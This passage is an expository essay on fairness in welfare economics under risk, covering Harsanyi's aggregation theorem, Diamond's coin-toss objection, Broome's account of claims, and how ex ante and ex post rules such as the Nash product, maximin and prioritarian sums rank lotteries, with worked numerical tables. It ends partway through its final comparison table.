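# Ex ante and ex post fairness, and dynamic consistency, when many people's utilities are combined under risk

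## Prospects, expected utility and Harsanyi's theorem

Many decisions affect several people and have results that nobody can foresee, such as how a health service allocates a scarce drug, where a city builds flood defences, or which recruits a draft board picks. Welfare economists and moral philosophers ask how to rank the options with everyone's interests in view. They usually call whoever does the ranking the planner, which may be a person, a committee or a program. The planner can judge fairness by the chances each person has at the start or by what each person ends up with, and the two judgments often conflict. The choice between them also affects dynamic consistency, which is whether a plan that was best at the start is still best when its later steps come due.

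Harsanyi (1955) proved the subject's central theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. A planner who ranks risky options by the usual standards of rational choice, and who follows people's preferences whenever they all agree, must rank the options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. With equal weights, an outcome in which two people have a utility of 5 each is exactly as good as one in which the first has 10 and the second has 0. Much of the later work on fairness under risk is an attempt to avoid this result or to accommodate it.

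### One dose, two people and a coin

Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single, indivisible dose of a drug. Each has utility 1 with the dose and 0 without it. The planner can give the dose to Ann, or toss a fair coin and give it to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails. The economist Peter Diamond used an example of this form in 1967 to object to Harsanyi. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) retells it with one unit of an indivisible good.

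| Option | Person | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | Bob | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Give it to Ann | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each option in the table is a prospect, which specifies what each person gets in each possible state of the world and the probability of each state. The states here are heads and tails. A person's expected utility is the average of their utilities in the different states, weighted by the probability of each state. Ann's expected utility from the coin is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

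Ex ante means before the uncertainty is resolved, and ex post means after. Tossing the coin treats Ann and Bob equally ex ante, since each has an even chance of getting the dose. Ex post, one of them has the dose and the other has nothing, as with the direct gift. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, lists American policies that also give people equal chances but unequal results, among them random tax audits, calls for jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery. Under the income tax, by contrast, people with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same amount, so they are treated equally ex post as well.

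### Utilities and the axioms behind them

The utilities in the table represent how a person ranks gambles, not amounts of happiness. They come from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. If Ann's utility is 1 for a new bicycle and 0 for none, and she is indifferent between a second-hand bicycle for certain and a 70 per cent chance of the new one, then her utility for the second-hand bicycle is 0.7. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) builds a whole scale in this way and shows that the utility of a gamble always equals the expected utility of its outcomes. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Ann's utilities would still represent the same ranking of gambles if they were all multiplied by 7 or increased by 3. We cannot yet compare Ann's 0.7 with Bob's 0.7.

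Such a scale exists if the ranking of prospects meets four axioms. The ranking must be complete, covering any two prospects, and transitive, containing no cycles. It must also be continuous, which rules out an outcome so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs any benefit. The fourth axiom, independence, is the one people dispute. It requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same probability, does not change their ranking. For example, if a sure 6 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0, then a one-in-ten chance of 6 is better than a one-in-twenty chance of 10, with 0 otherwise in both cases. Epstein and Segal trace the axiom's appeal to the fact that heads and tails exclude each other, so a person never has both outcomes of a lottery together, as they might have wine with a steak.

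State dominance is a weaker requirement, and any ranking by expected utility satisfies it. It requires that one prospect be ranked at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Suppose a planner ranks outcomes by their totals. A coin toss that yields (5, 5) on heads and (4, 4) on tails is then at least as good as one that yields (6, 3) on heads and (2, 5) on tails, because the totals are 10 against 9 on heads and 8 against 7 on tails. A planner who ranks outcomes differently may get different verdicts from the same axiom.

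Ex ante Pareto connects the planner's ranking with people's interests, which the previous two axioms do not. Under ex ante Pareto, if everyone has a higher expected utility in one prospect than in another, the first is better. For example, a fair coin toss that gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails, is better than a certain 4 for each, because the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5. Economists also use Pareto indifference, under which two prospects are equally good if everyone has the same expected utility in both. Under strong Pareto, a prospect is better if it gives someone a higher expected utility and nobody a lower one.

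### Four ways to combine utilities

The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum of n people's utilities, u₁ + … + uₙ, where uᵢ is person i's utility in the outcome. To use it, the planner must be able to compare gains and losses across people, for example to judge whether Ann gains more than Bob loses. Who is better off to begin with does not affect the ranking.

The Nash product is (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), where dᵢ is person i's fallback, the utility that person would have if the group reached no agreement. John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. It doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If all of Ann's utilities are doubled, including her fallback, every product doubles and the order of the options stays the same.

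Maximin ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, min(u₁, …, uₙ), so it requires comparing people's utility levels but not their gains and losses. The prioritarian rule ranks them by the sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is increasing and concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, as the square root does. A gain of a given size therefore counts for more the worse off its recipient is, and the planner needs to compare both levels and differences.

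The four rules can disagree even when there is no risk. In the table below, the fallbacks are zero and g is the square root.

| Utilities of Ann and Bob | Sum | Nash product | Maximin | Prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 4 | **104** | 400 | 4 | 12 |
| 64 and 25 | 89 | **1,600** | 25 | **13** |
| 36 and 36 | 72 | 1,296 | **36** | 12 |

The Nash product and the prioritarian rule agree because ranking by a product of positive gains gives the same order as ranking by the sum of their logarithms, and the logarithm is concave.

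Under risk, the planner has to decide when to apply the formula. An ex ante rule calculates each person's expected utility and then applies the formula to those expectations. An ex post rule applies the formula to each final outcome and then takes the expected value. For Ann, Bob and the dose, the order matters for every rule but one.

| Rule | Coin, ex ante | Coin, ex post | Dose to Ann, either way |
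|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash product | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the utilitarian rule gives the same ranking whether it is applied ex ante or ex post. The other formulas rank the coin above its alternatives ex ante and equal to them ex post.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

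Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the theorem in its modern form. Take a fixed group of n people, a set of outcomes, and all the lotteries over those outcomes. Suppose that:

- each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the expected utility axioms, so that some expected utility function Uᵢ represents it;
- the planner's ranking satisfies them too, so that some expected utility function W represents it;
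- the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is.

Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

With Pareto indifference alone, the weights may be positive, negative or zero. If the planner also respects strong Pareto, the weights can all be chosen to be positive. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to artificial agents with several objectives. It assumes only Pareto indifference, so that the planner may go against a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent.

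Pareto indifference implies that two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities have the same value of W, so W depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. The expected utility axioms make W linear in probabilities, which means that its value for a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries is halfway between its values for the two, and similarly for other mixtures. Each person's expected utility is linear in the same sense, so mixing two lotteries mixes their lists of expected utilities in the same proportions. W must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

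Gustafsson and Kowalczyk work through the argument for two people. In the drug example, the argument starts from a comparison between tossing a coin for one dose and tossing a coin to decide whether two doses arrive or none.

| Option | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dose, by coin | Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | Bob | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Two doses or none | Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
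| | Bob | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Ann has the same expected utility in both prospects, and so does Bob, so by Pareto indifference the two are equally good. Write W(x, y) for the planner's utility when Ann has x and Bob has y, and set W(0, 0) = 0. Then

½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0),

and therefore W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1). The value of helping both is the value of helping Ann plus the value of helping Bob. In-between levels follow from the way the utility scale works. If Ann's utility for some outcome is 0.7, she is indifferent between that outcome and a 70 per cent chance of utility 1. With Bob at 0 in either case, the planner must be indifferent as well, and W(0.7, 0) = 0.7 × W(1, 0). The same holds for Bob. Repeating the first comparison with in-between levels x and y gives W(x, y) = x·W(1, 0) + y·W(0, 1), a weighted sum whose weights are the values of helping each person alone.

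The first step of this argument is the one most relevant to an egalitarian. The prospect of two doses or none always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while allocating one dose by coin toss always leaves them unequal, but Pareto indifference requires the planner to treat the two prospects as equally good.

Harsanyi's own proof relied on an assumption that he did not state until 1992. The assumption is roughly that the planner can recombine people's outcomes freely, as in the table above, where two doses appear although only one exists. Later authors proved the theorem without it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, do so by writing each alternative as a column of people's utilities. Whenever one alternative's column is a combination of others, they can construct two lotteries between which everyone is indifferent. Pareto indifference then fixes the planner's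 utility for that alternative.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Since the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, a planner can multiply Ann's utilities by ten, divide her weight by ten, and rank everything as before. Fixing the weights requires a further assumption, such as a way of comparing people or a common scale. Peitler and Schlag set each person's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1 and then add with equal weights. In their example of a firm that sells to students and adults, the choice of scale reverses the ranking of two pricing policies. With separate prices for the two groups, students enjoy a consumer surplus (the value of a purchase beyond its price) of $10,000 and adults $61,250; with a single price the figures are $2,500 and $80,000. In dollars, the single price is better for consumers, by 82,500 to 71,250. If each group's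 surplus is instead measured as a share of what it would be if the good were free, with equally many people in each group, separate prices are better, by 0.50 to about 0.39. Both calculations are weighted sums, and Harsanyi's premises give no reason to prefer either.

The theorem also assumes that everyone, including the planner, uses the same probabilities. Suppose Ann gives heads a probability of 0.6, Bob gives tails a probability of 0.6, and they can bet on the coin, with the winner gaining 10 units of utility and the loser losing 12. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so both want the bet, although it lowers their total utility by 2 however the coin lands. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. Mongin and Pivato explain that when people hold their own subjective probabilities, the theorem's premises cannot all hold unless people with different utilities happen to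 have the same beliefs. A planner with good reason to overrule someone's beliefs therefore has a reason unrelated to equality to doubt ex ante Pareto.

Amartya Sen raised a more radical doubt about what the result means. He accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, because the utilities in the sum measure attitudes to gambles, with "no independent concept of individual utilities" behind them. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes this passage and explains that a classical utilitarian adds up welfare, while Harsanyi's planner adds up utilities that might be a nonlinear function of welfare. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.47, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.16, though total well-being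 is the same. A planner who sums these utilities is therefore a prioritarian about well-being, giving more weight to gains for the worse off.

Defenders of Harsanyi have tried to answer Sen in different ways. One is to assume Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a prospect is good for a person exactly to the extent of that person's expected well-being. Utility is then a linear function of well-being, and Sen's objection lapses. But the hypothesis implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is exactly as good as keeping what one has, which few people would accept at first sight. Fleurbaey and Mongin instead start with an observer who already adds up welfare when there is no risk, and assume that this observer's ranking extends to lotteries in keeping with Harsanyi's premises. Under some technical conditions, the welfare numbers in the observer's sum must then also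 be expected-utility numbers. This answers Sen only for a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises, and it still leaves the weights unequal. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that before decision theory "well-being" did not pick out one exact quantity, so there was no definite scale from which Harsanyi's utilities could depart.

This dispute matters little in practice for fairness. If people are cautious about risks to their own well-being, and the planner dislikes inequality in well-being to the same degree, the planner can add up utilities and satisfy every premise. Sen's point allows the planner this dislike of inequality in well-being, but not a dislike of inequality in the utilities themselves.

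### The premise that has to go

Even very simple numbers raise a problem for such a planner. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) gives a case like the following, in which the planner chooses between a gamble and a slightly lower but equal amount for certain.

| Option | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Ann | 80 | 20 | 50 |
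| | Bob | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Equal amounts | Ann | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| | Bob | 46 | 46 | 46 |

If the planner ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's utilities, an outcome with 80 and 20 scores about 13.42, and one with 46 each scores about 13.56. Equality is better whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by state dominance it is better before the toss. Yet Ann and Bob both have higher expected utility under the gamble, so by ex ante Pareto the gamble is better. Any planner who ranks 50 each above 80 and 20 faces the same conflict for some equal amount just below 50, as long as small changes in people's utilities do not upset that ranking.

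Keeping state dominance while giving up the rest of independence therefore doesn't solve the problem. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) shows that when population size can vary, state dominance and a few other axioms are enough to make the planner an expected utility maximiser. In the table, an ex ante prioritarian rule respects everyone's expectations but violates state dominance. An ex post prioritarian rule satisfies state dominance but fails to respect those expectations, since it imposes on Ann and Bob a certainty that neither wants.

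A planner who is averse to inequality in utilities must drop one of Harsanyi's premises. Diamond thought it should be expected utility theory, at least as a standard for the planner, because the theory does not allow a planner who is indifferent about which of two people receives a good to prefer deciding by a coin toss.

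## Diamond's objection: the value of a fair chance

Diamond made his objection in a two-page comment on Harsanyi's theorem. Applied to Ann, Bob and the single dose, it shows that a planner cannot accept all three of these claims:

- Giving the dose to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob.
- Tossing a fair coin for the dose is better than giving it to either of them outright.
- The planner's ranking satisfies state dominance.

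If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the dose under both the coin toss and a direct gift to her. If it lands tails, the toss gives the dose to Bob and the gift gives it to Ann, but these outcomes are equally good because the planner is indifferent about who gets it. Each option is therefore at least as good as the other in every state, so state dominance makes them equally good before the toss. Independence leads to the same conclusion. An even mixture of "Ann gets it" with itself is the gift, and an even mixture of "Bob gets it" and "Ann gets it" is the toss. Since the planner is indifferent between Ann and Bob getting the dose, the two mixtures must rank equally. Ex ante Pareto does not rank the two options, since Ann does better with the gift and Bob with the toss.

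Almost everyone accepts that Ann getting the dose is as good as Bob getting it, because nothing distinguishes the two people. Diamond rejected state dominance and independence as requirements on the planner, though he did not object to them as requirements on Ann and Bob. Harsanyi rejected the claim that tossing the coin is better. The philosopher John Broome accepts that claim and also keeps state dominance. He thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, when it describes the outcomes only by who gets the dose.

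### Harsanyi's denial, and other reasons to draw lots

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975. As Segal summarizes his main point in *Randomization and Fairness*, a lottery does not create an equal allocation, because one person still ends up with the good and the other with nothing. Harsanyi added that birth already works as a lottery. A related complaint is that a planner who valued the coin toss would have to keep tossing forever. Harsanyi advised anyone who found the sum of utilities not egalitarian enough to give up the Pareto premise and keep the axioms of rational choice.

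If Harsanyi is right, something other than the value of a chance has to explain why so many people want the coin, and there are several possible explanations. One comes from the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Nobody had drawn lots. Epstein and Segal quote the judge, who thought that lots would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing and would also have helped to "guard against partiality and oppression". His second reason does not depend on the value of a chance, because a lottery leaves less room for bribes and prejudice whoever wins it.

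Lotteries also spare officials from "playing God". An official who has to rank a 60-year-old patient, a 25-year-old and a five-day-old baby may be glad to let a lottery decide. Harsanyi thought this relief was self-deception, since nobody has to follow the result of a coin toss. Another reason to use lotteries is that people may behave differently after a fair draw. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, mentions that the fairness of a military draft may affect recruits' morale and how well they fight.

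An expected utility maximiser can count all of these effects, and some people defend lotteries on that basis. Peterson, in *The moral importance of selecting people randomly*, argues from purely consequentialist premises that governments should distribute pandemic flu vaccine by lottery, and criticises the priority that several governments gave to people who contribute more to society. But Al Hashmi, in *Lotteries and Immigration*, doubts that a lottery is the ideal way to keep bias out of the selection of immigrants.

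To separate Diamond's claim from these effects, suppose that the planner is impartial, that nobody will ever learn how the planner chose, and that the choice is no burden. Diamond claims that the coin is still better. Some writers with no stake in Harsanyi's theorem disagree. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, considers a rescuer who can reach only one of two castaways, and finds no convincing argument that the rescuer must draw lots instead of picking someone. He still thinks lotteries are a sensible practice, partly because they make hard choices easier to bear, but he opposes blaming people who choose without one.

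### Broome on claims

Broome has the most developed account of why a draw would be fair in itself. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) argued that utilitarianism cannot explain when fairness calls for a random choice. In later work he built a theory around claims. A person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to them is a duty owed to them. A claim may come from need, a right or a debt of gratitude, but being able to benefit from a good does not always give someone a claim to it. For example, a cook who needs an onion has no claim to one from most people who own onions.

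For Broome, fairness requires that claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength, so it concerns only how people are treated relative to one another. If the planner pours the dose down the sink, that is perfectly fair to Ann and Bob, because their claims are equal and neither is satisfied at all. It would still be wrong, since claims also ought to be satisfied and the dose would do somebody good. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, stresses that a lottery is therefore always second best in terms of fairness. It treats Ann and Bob equally in the procedure but unequally in the result, whereas a direct gift treats them unequally in both and wasting the dose treats them equally in both. Whether to hold the lottery depends on whether the benefit of the dose outweighs the unfairness that remains. On this theory, two children who would rather lose a Sunday outing than watch a sibling win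 the draw for it have a valid point.

Broome wrote that an equal chance gives each person a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claim, and many readers took him to mean that a chance of the good is a substitute for the good. Henning objects with an example in which several hungry people want the only can of food, and someone proposes giving each of them a can opener before deciding who gets the can. An opener is useful to someone who might still get the can, but it doesn't console those who never do, and nobody has reason to prefer this procedure to one that gives the can and a single opener to the same person. Piller replies that Broome doesn't need chances to be goods. An equal chance partly satisfies the demand that people be treated equally, but the loser's claim to the good itself goes wholly unsatisfied.

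### Describing the outcomes more finely

If unfairness is bad, the description of an outcome should include it. Bob losing after a fair draw is then a different outcome from Bob losing without a draw, much as getting money honestly differs from getting it dishonestly.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann gets the dose; Bob loses after a fair draw | Bob gets the dose; Ann loses after a fair draw |
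| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the dose; Bob loses with no draw | Ann gets the dose; Bob loses with no draw |

State dominance no longer makes the two options equal, because the gift is worse in both states. Harsanyi's sum is also compatible with preferring the toss. Suppose that being passed over without a draw lowers Bob's utility by f. The total is then 1 − f for the gift, however the coin lands, and 1 for the toss, so a utilitarian planner prefers the toss.

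One worry about this move is that it could rescue any preference. Someone who prefers London to New York, New York to Paris and Paris to London seems to violate transitivity, but could insist that London with Paris as the alternative is a different outcome from London with New York as the alternative. If that is allowed, the axioms rule nothing out. For the axioms to have any content, two outcomes must count as different only when the difference gives somebody a good reason to prefer one of them. Broome's theory of claims supplies such a reason in the case of the dose, since Bob has a complaint about the gift that he doesn't have after the toss. But anyone who agrees with Harsanyi that the draw has no moral value will deny that the complaint is a good one. The axioms are compatible with both positions, so the dispute is about fairness, as it was for Diamond.

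*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) raises the other worry, about consistency, as an open question for any such description. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the planner ranks all lotteries over the outcomes, and "Bob loses after a fair draw" is now one of the outcomes. So the planner has to rank a prospect in which Bob is certain to lose after a fair draw. That prospect is impossible, because a draw that Bob is certain to lose isn't fair. Either the planner ranks impossible prospects, or someone has to prove the theorem again for a smaller set of lotteries.

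Karni avoids the contradiction by treating whole procedures as outcomes. "Toss a coin for the dose" is one procedure and "give it to Ann" is another, and the planner ranks lotteries over procedures. Any procedure can occur with any probability, so Harsanyi's axioms apply and the planner adds up utilities as before. But a person's utility for a procedure need not be proportional to their chance of getting the dose. In Karni's example, Ann's utility for a procedure that gives her the dose with probability α is the square root of α, and Bob's is the square root of 1 − α. Their sum is 1 for a direct gift and peaks at about 1.41 for a fair coin, so the planner ranks the fair coin highest.

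Karni's theory gives up a rule that most decision theorists take for granted, that only the overall probabilities of a lottery matter and not the stages in which it unfolds. Suppose a mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can toss a coin in another room and then announce who gets the ticket, or she can toss it in front of the children. The chances are the same, but Karni's theory lets the mother and the children prefer the open toss, because after a toss in the other room the children see only an arbitrary decision. That preference is plausible, but it depends on people knowing about the draw, whereas Diamond claimed that the chances themselves matter.

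### Attitudes to risk and chances as goods

Bradley and Stefánsson ask what people and planners must be like for Diamond's judgement to be right. Suppose $100 will go to either Ann or Bob. Let c be the sure amount that each of them finds just as good as an even chance of the $100. Let e be the amount for which the planner finds giving e to each of them just as good as giving $100 to one and nothing to the other. If the planner respects ex ante Pareto, tossing a coin for the $100 is better than giving it directly to one of them exactly when e is less than c, which means that the planner is more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk.

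If Ann and Bob are risk-neutral, c is $50. A planner with any aversion to inequality in money has a lower e and will therefore toss the coin. If instead each person's utility is the square root of the money they receive, an even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as $25 for certain, so c is $25. A planner who adds up their utilities gives the $100 gift a total of 10, the same as $25 each, so e is also $25. The coin then ties with the gift, as we would expect from Harsanyi's theorem.

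Until recently, most work on the problem assumed that people maximise expected utility, even where the planner does not. Relaxing that assumption might seem to help Diamond. The leading alternative is rank-dependent utility theory, which Lara Buchak has defended as an account of rational choice. In this theory, a gamble that yields utility 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has the value r(p), where the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. Defenders usually make r convex, so that chances short of certainty count for less than in expected utility theory.

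Bradley and Stefánsson work through the case of two patients who need one kidney, with r(p) = p². An even chance of the kidney is worth a quarter as much as the kidney, so a lottery gives the two patients a total of ½ and a direct gift gives 1. A planner who maximises the total will avoid the lottery because of the risk it imposes. Even if the planner applies the square-root prioritarian rule to these values, the lottery only ties with the gift, because √¼ + √¼ = 1. Only a planner who is more averse to inequality than that would prefer the lottery, and the theory does not explain why planners should be more averse to inequality than patients are to risk.

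Variants of the theory do not do much better:

- Some psychologists use a risk function that overweights small probabilities and underweights the rest. If a one-in-three chance is worth 0.36 and an even chance 0.45, a planner who maximises the total will hold a lottery among three patients (1.08 in all) and refuse one between two (0.9).
- Buchak recommends that a planner who does not know people's attitudes to risk assume the most cautious attitude within reason. But she would have the planner apply the same caution to inequality, so the lottery again fails to come out ahead.
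- If the planner's own ranking is rank-dependent, it satisfies state dominance, and Diamond's judgement is impossible from the start.

On the theory that Bradley and Stefánsson favour, chances are among the goods people can have. The value of an outcome may therefore depend on how probable it was, and a chance can have diminishing marginal value, as money does. Suppose that going from no chance to an even chance is worth 0.6 to each of the two patients, and going from there to certainty is worth another 0.4. The lottery then produces 1.2 units of good, while the direct gift produces 1. A planner who maximises the total will hold the lottery, and one who cares about equality has a further reason to do so, because chances are now among the goods to be shared equally.

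Their evidence that people value chances in this way comes from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red and half black than on one whose mix they do not know. Suppose the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black. The chance of drawing red is then either 1 or 0, so a bet on red is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average, while a known even chance is worth 0.6. The assumption that explains this preference also supports the lottery for the kidney, without a special premise about how planners and patients differ.

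Henning would call this double counting. He imagines a person in danger who can hope either for a fair lottery or for a rescuer who has already written a name on a piece of paper. If the person thinks it equally likely that the name is theirs, the prospect of survival is ½ either way, and Henning sees no reason to give anything up for the lottery. He allows that a dislike of unknown odds might change this, so he then supposes that the person is slightly more confident than not that the paper bears their name. If a chance were a good in its own right, it could still be better to hope for the lottery, despite the lower prospect of survival, which Henning considers nonsense. With the numbers above, Bradley and Stefánsson's theory has this implication, because a 52 per cent probability that the name is the person's is worth 0.52 and the lottery is worth 0.6. Their explanation of the kidney case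 therefore depends on whether a dislike of unknown odds can be reasonable, which Henning leaves open.

Bradley and Stefánsson also hold that a chance is good for people whether or not they want it. That makes the theory less dependent on psychology, but it brings back the moral judgement that Harsanyi refused to make. And if chances are worth more to some people than to others, the best lottery may be biased, even between patients who need a kidney equally. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this but still argue for equal odds, because planners seldom know how people feel about risk and favouring risk-takers would encourage people to become less cautious.

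### When claims or benefits are unequal

In Diamond's example, tossing the coin doesn't lower total expected utility, which is 1 with or without it. When the benefits differ, fairness does lower the total. In *Fair Bias*, Segal (2004) considers a good that would give one person (Ann) a utility of 30 and another (Bob) a utility of 15. If their claims are proportional to their benefits, and their chances should be proportional to their claims, Ann should get the good with probability ⅔ and Bob ⅓.

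| How the planner chooses | Expected utilities of Ann and Bob | Total | Sum of square roots | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 30 and 0 | **30** | 5.48 | 0 |
| Weighted lottery, ⅔ to ⅓ | 20 and 5 | 25 | **6.71** | 100 |
| Fair coin | 15 and 7.5 | 22.5 | 6.61 | **112.5** |

The weighted lottery loses a sixth of the total and the fair coin a quarter. Segal proves that adding the square roots of expected utilities always leads to chances proportional to benefits, and that no other way of combining them does. The Nash product always leads to even chances here, however much more one person stands to gain. For two people, proportional chances lose at most about 17 per cent of the largest possible total, while a fair coin can lose nearly half. The loss from proportional chances is greatest when the smaller benefit is about two-fifths of the larger.

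Diamond's judgement implies that a fair chance is worth some sacrifice, though it doesn't determine how much. A planner who strictly prefers the coin when the benefits are equal will still prefer it when they differ very slightly, unless tiny differences can change the ranking. Broome argues similarly that if only an exact tie called for a lottery, the smallest difference between two claims would outweigh fairness, which is hard to believe if fairness is important. Suppose being passed over without a draw harms Bob by an amount f, which no formal argument determines. The planner should then toss a fair coin for Segal's good, rather than give it to Ann, if f is more than 7.5.

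Broome's view is harder to defend when one person has much more at stake than another. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines that one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, proportionality seems to require a lottery with odds of 999 to 1. The expected loss is tiny, but Hooker asks how it could be right to take any risk of letting her die, and he sees nothing unfair in simply giving her the medicine.

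Piller defends Broome with a case in which the benefit is the same and only the claims differ. Two colleagues finish a task early, and one of them may go home. If one did 51 per cent of the work and the other 49, sending the first home outright deprives the second of a 49 per cent chance, which is seriously unfair, while a weighted lottery risks only a slightly unfair result. If the split was 90 to 10, sending the first home deprives the second of only a small chance, while a lottery might send home the person who did a tenth of the work. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only between people whose claims are similar. This makes Broome's theory fit most people's judgements about the finger, but it also makes the theory less precise, since it includes no method for comparing the two kinds of unfairness.

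Giving people a fair chance can sacrifice even more good when the groups differ in size. Frances Kamm discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one, and one procedure she considers fair saves the five with probability ⅚. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that the planner should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness. On average, the coin would save three people, two fewer than choosing the five directly, and Kamm's lottery would save about 4.3.

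Segal uses an example to ask how a planner's lottery should change with the number of people who can be saved. A volcano is about to erupt on an island with 100 people in the north and 50 in the south, and a boat can make one trip to one end. With 50 seats or fewer, the boat will be full wherever it goes, so the planner can send it north with probability ⅔ and draw lots for the seats on arrival. This gives all 150 people the same chance of rescue without reducing the number saved. Beyond 50 seats, each extra seat up to 100 lets the boat save one more person if it goes north but no more if it goes south. Segal thinks the probability of going north should therefore rise. It rises from ⅔ to ⅘ at 100 seats if the planner maximizes the sum of the square roots of people's chances of rescue. Maximizing the product of the chances, known as the Nash product, keeps it at ⅔, which Segal counts against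 that rule. With 100 seats, the square-root rule saves 90 people on average and the Nash product about 83. Broome would send the boat north for certain and save 100.

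## Fairness applied to expected utilities

Ex ante rules that favour equality, such as the Nash product, maximin or a sum of square roots, formalise Diamond's judgement. For Ann, Bob and the dose, all three rank the coin toss above the direct gift.

This happens because tossing a coin between two prospects gives each person the average of their expected utilities under the two. If one prospect favours Ann and the other favours Bob, the averages are more equal than the expected utilities under either prospect. But if a third person, Carol, is worst off whoever wins the toss, maximin gives no value to a fair chance between Ann and Bob.

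*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) applies the same idea to costs. It studies where to put a facility when the planner wants to protect whoever bears the largest cost, and compares minimising the largest expected cost (ex ante) with minimising the expected value of the largest cost (ex post). Suppose Ann and Bob live at opposite ends of a mile-long road and a clinic could go anywhere along it. If a coin toss decides which end gets the clinic, each has an expected journey of half a mile, the same as with a clinic in the middle, so the ex ante objective ranks the two plans equally. The ex post objective favours the middle, because after the toss one of them always has to travel the full mile.

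Ex ante rules satisfy ex ante Pareto, since each formula gives a higher value when everyone's expected utility rises. For the Nash product, this holds only if everyone's expected utility is at least their fallback, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Strong Pareto also requires a higher value when some people gain and nobody loses. Maximin violates it by ignoring gains to people who aren't the worst off. The Nash product violates it when someone expects no gain over their fallback, since the product is then zero whatever the others get.

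### The break with independence and state dominance

Suppose the fallbacks are zero and there are two possible outcomes. One gives Ann a utility of 3 and Bob a utility of 1, written (3, 1), and the other gives (1, 3). Each has a Nash product of 3, so the planner is indifferent between them. A fair coin toss between them gives expected utilities of (2, 2) and a product of 4, so the planner prefers the toss to either outcome. This violates independence, which implies, as with the dose, that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either.

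The conflict arises even if the planner is not indifferent between the two outcomes. Peitler and Schlag consider a bargaining problem in which two people can have (1, 0), (0, 1) or any lottery between them. The Nash solution selects the even lottery, so a planner whose ranking agrees with it must rank that lottery above both (1, 0) and (0, 1). By independence, ranking the lottery above (1, 0) implies that (0, 1) is better than (1, 0), and ranking it above (0, 1) implies the reverse. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's bargaining solution, which gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain, leads to the same contradiction.

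To see the break with state dominance, add a third option that gives (3.2, 1) for certain.

| Formula | (3.2, 1) for certain | Coin toss, either outcome | Coin toss, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 3.2 | 3 | **4** |
| Sum of square roots | 2.79 | 2.73 | **2.83** |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | **2** |

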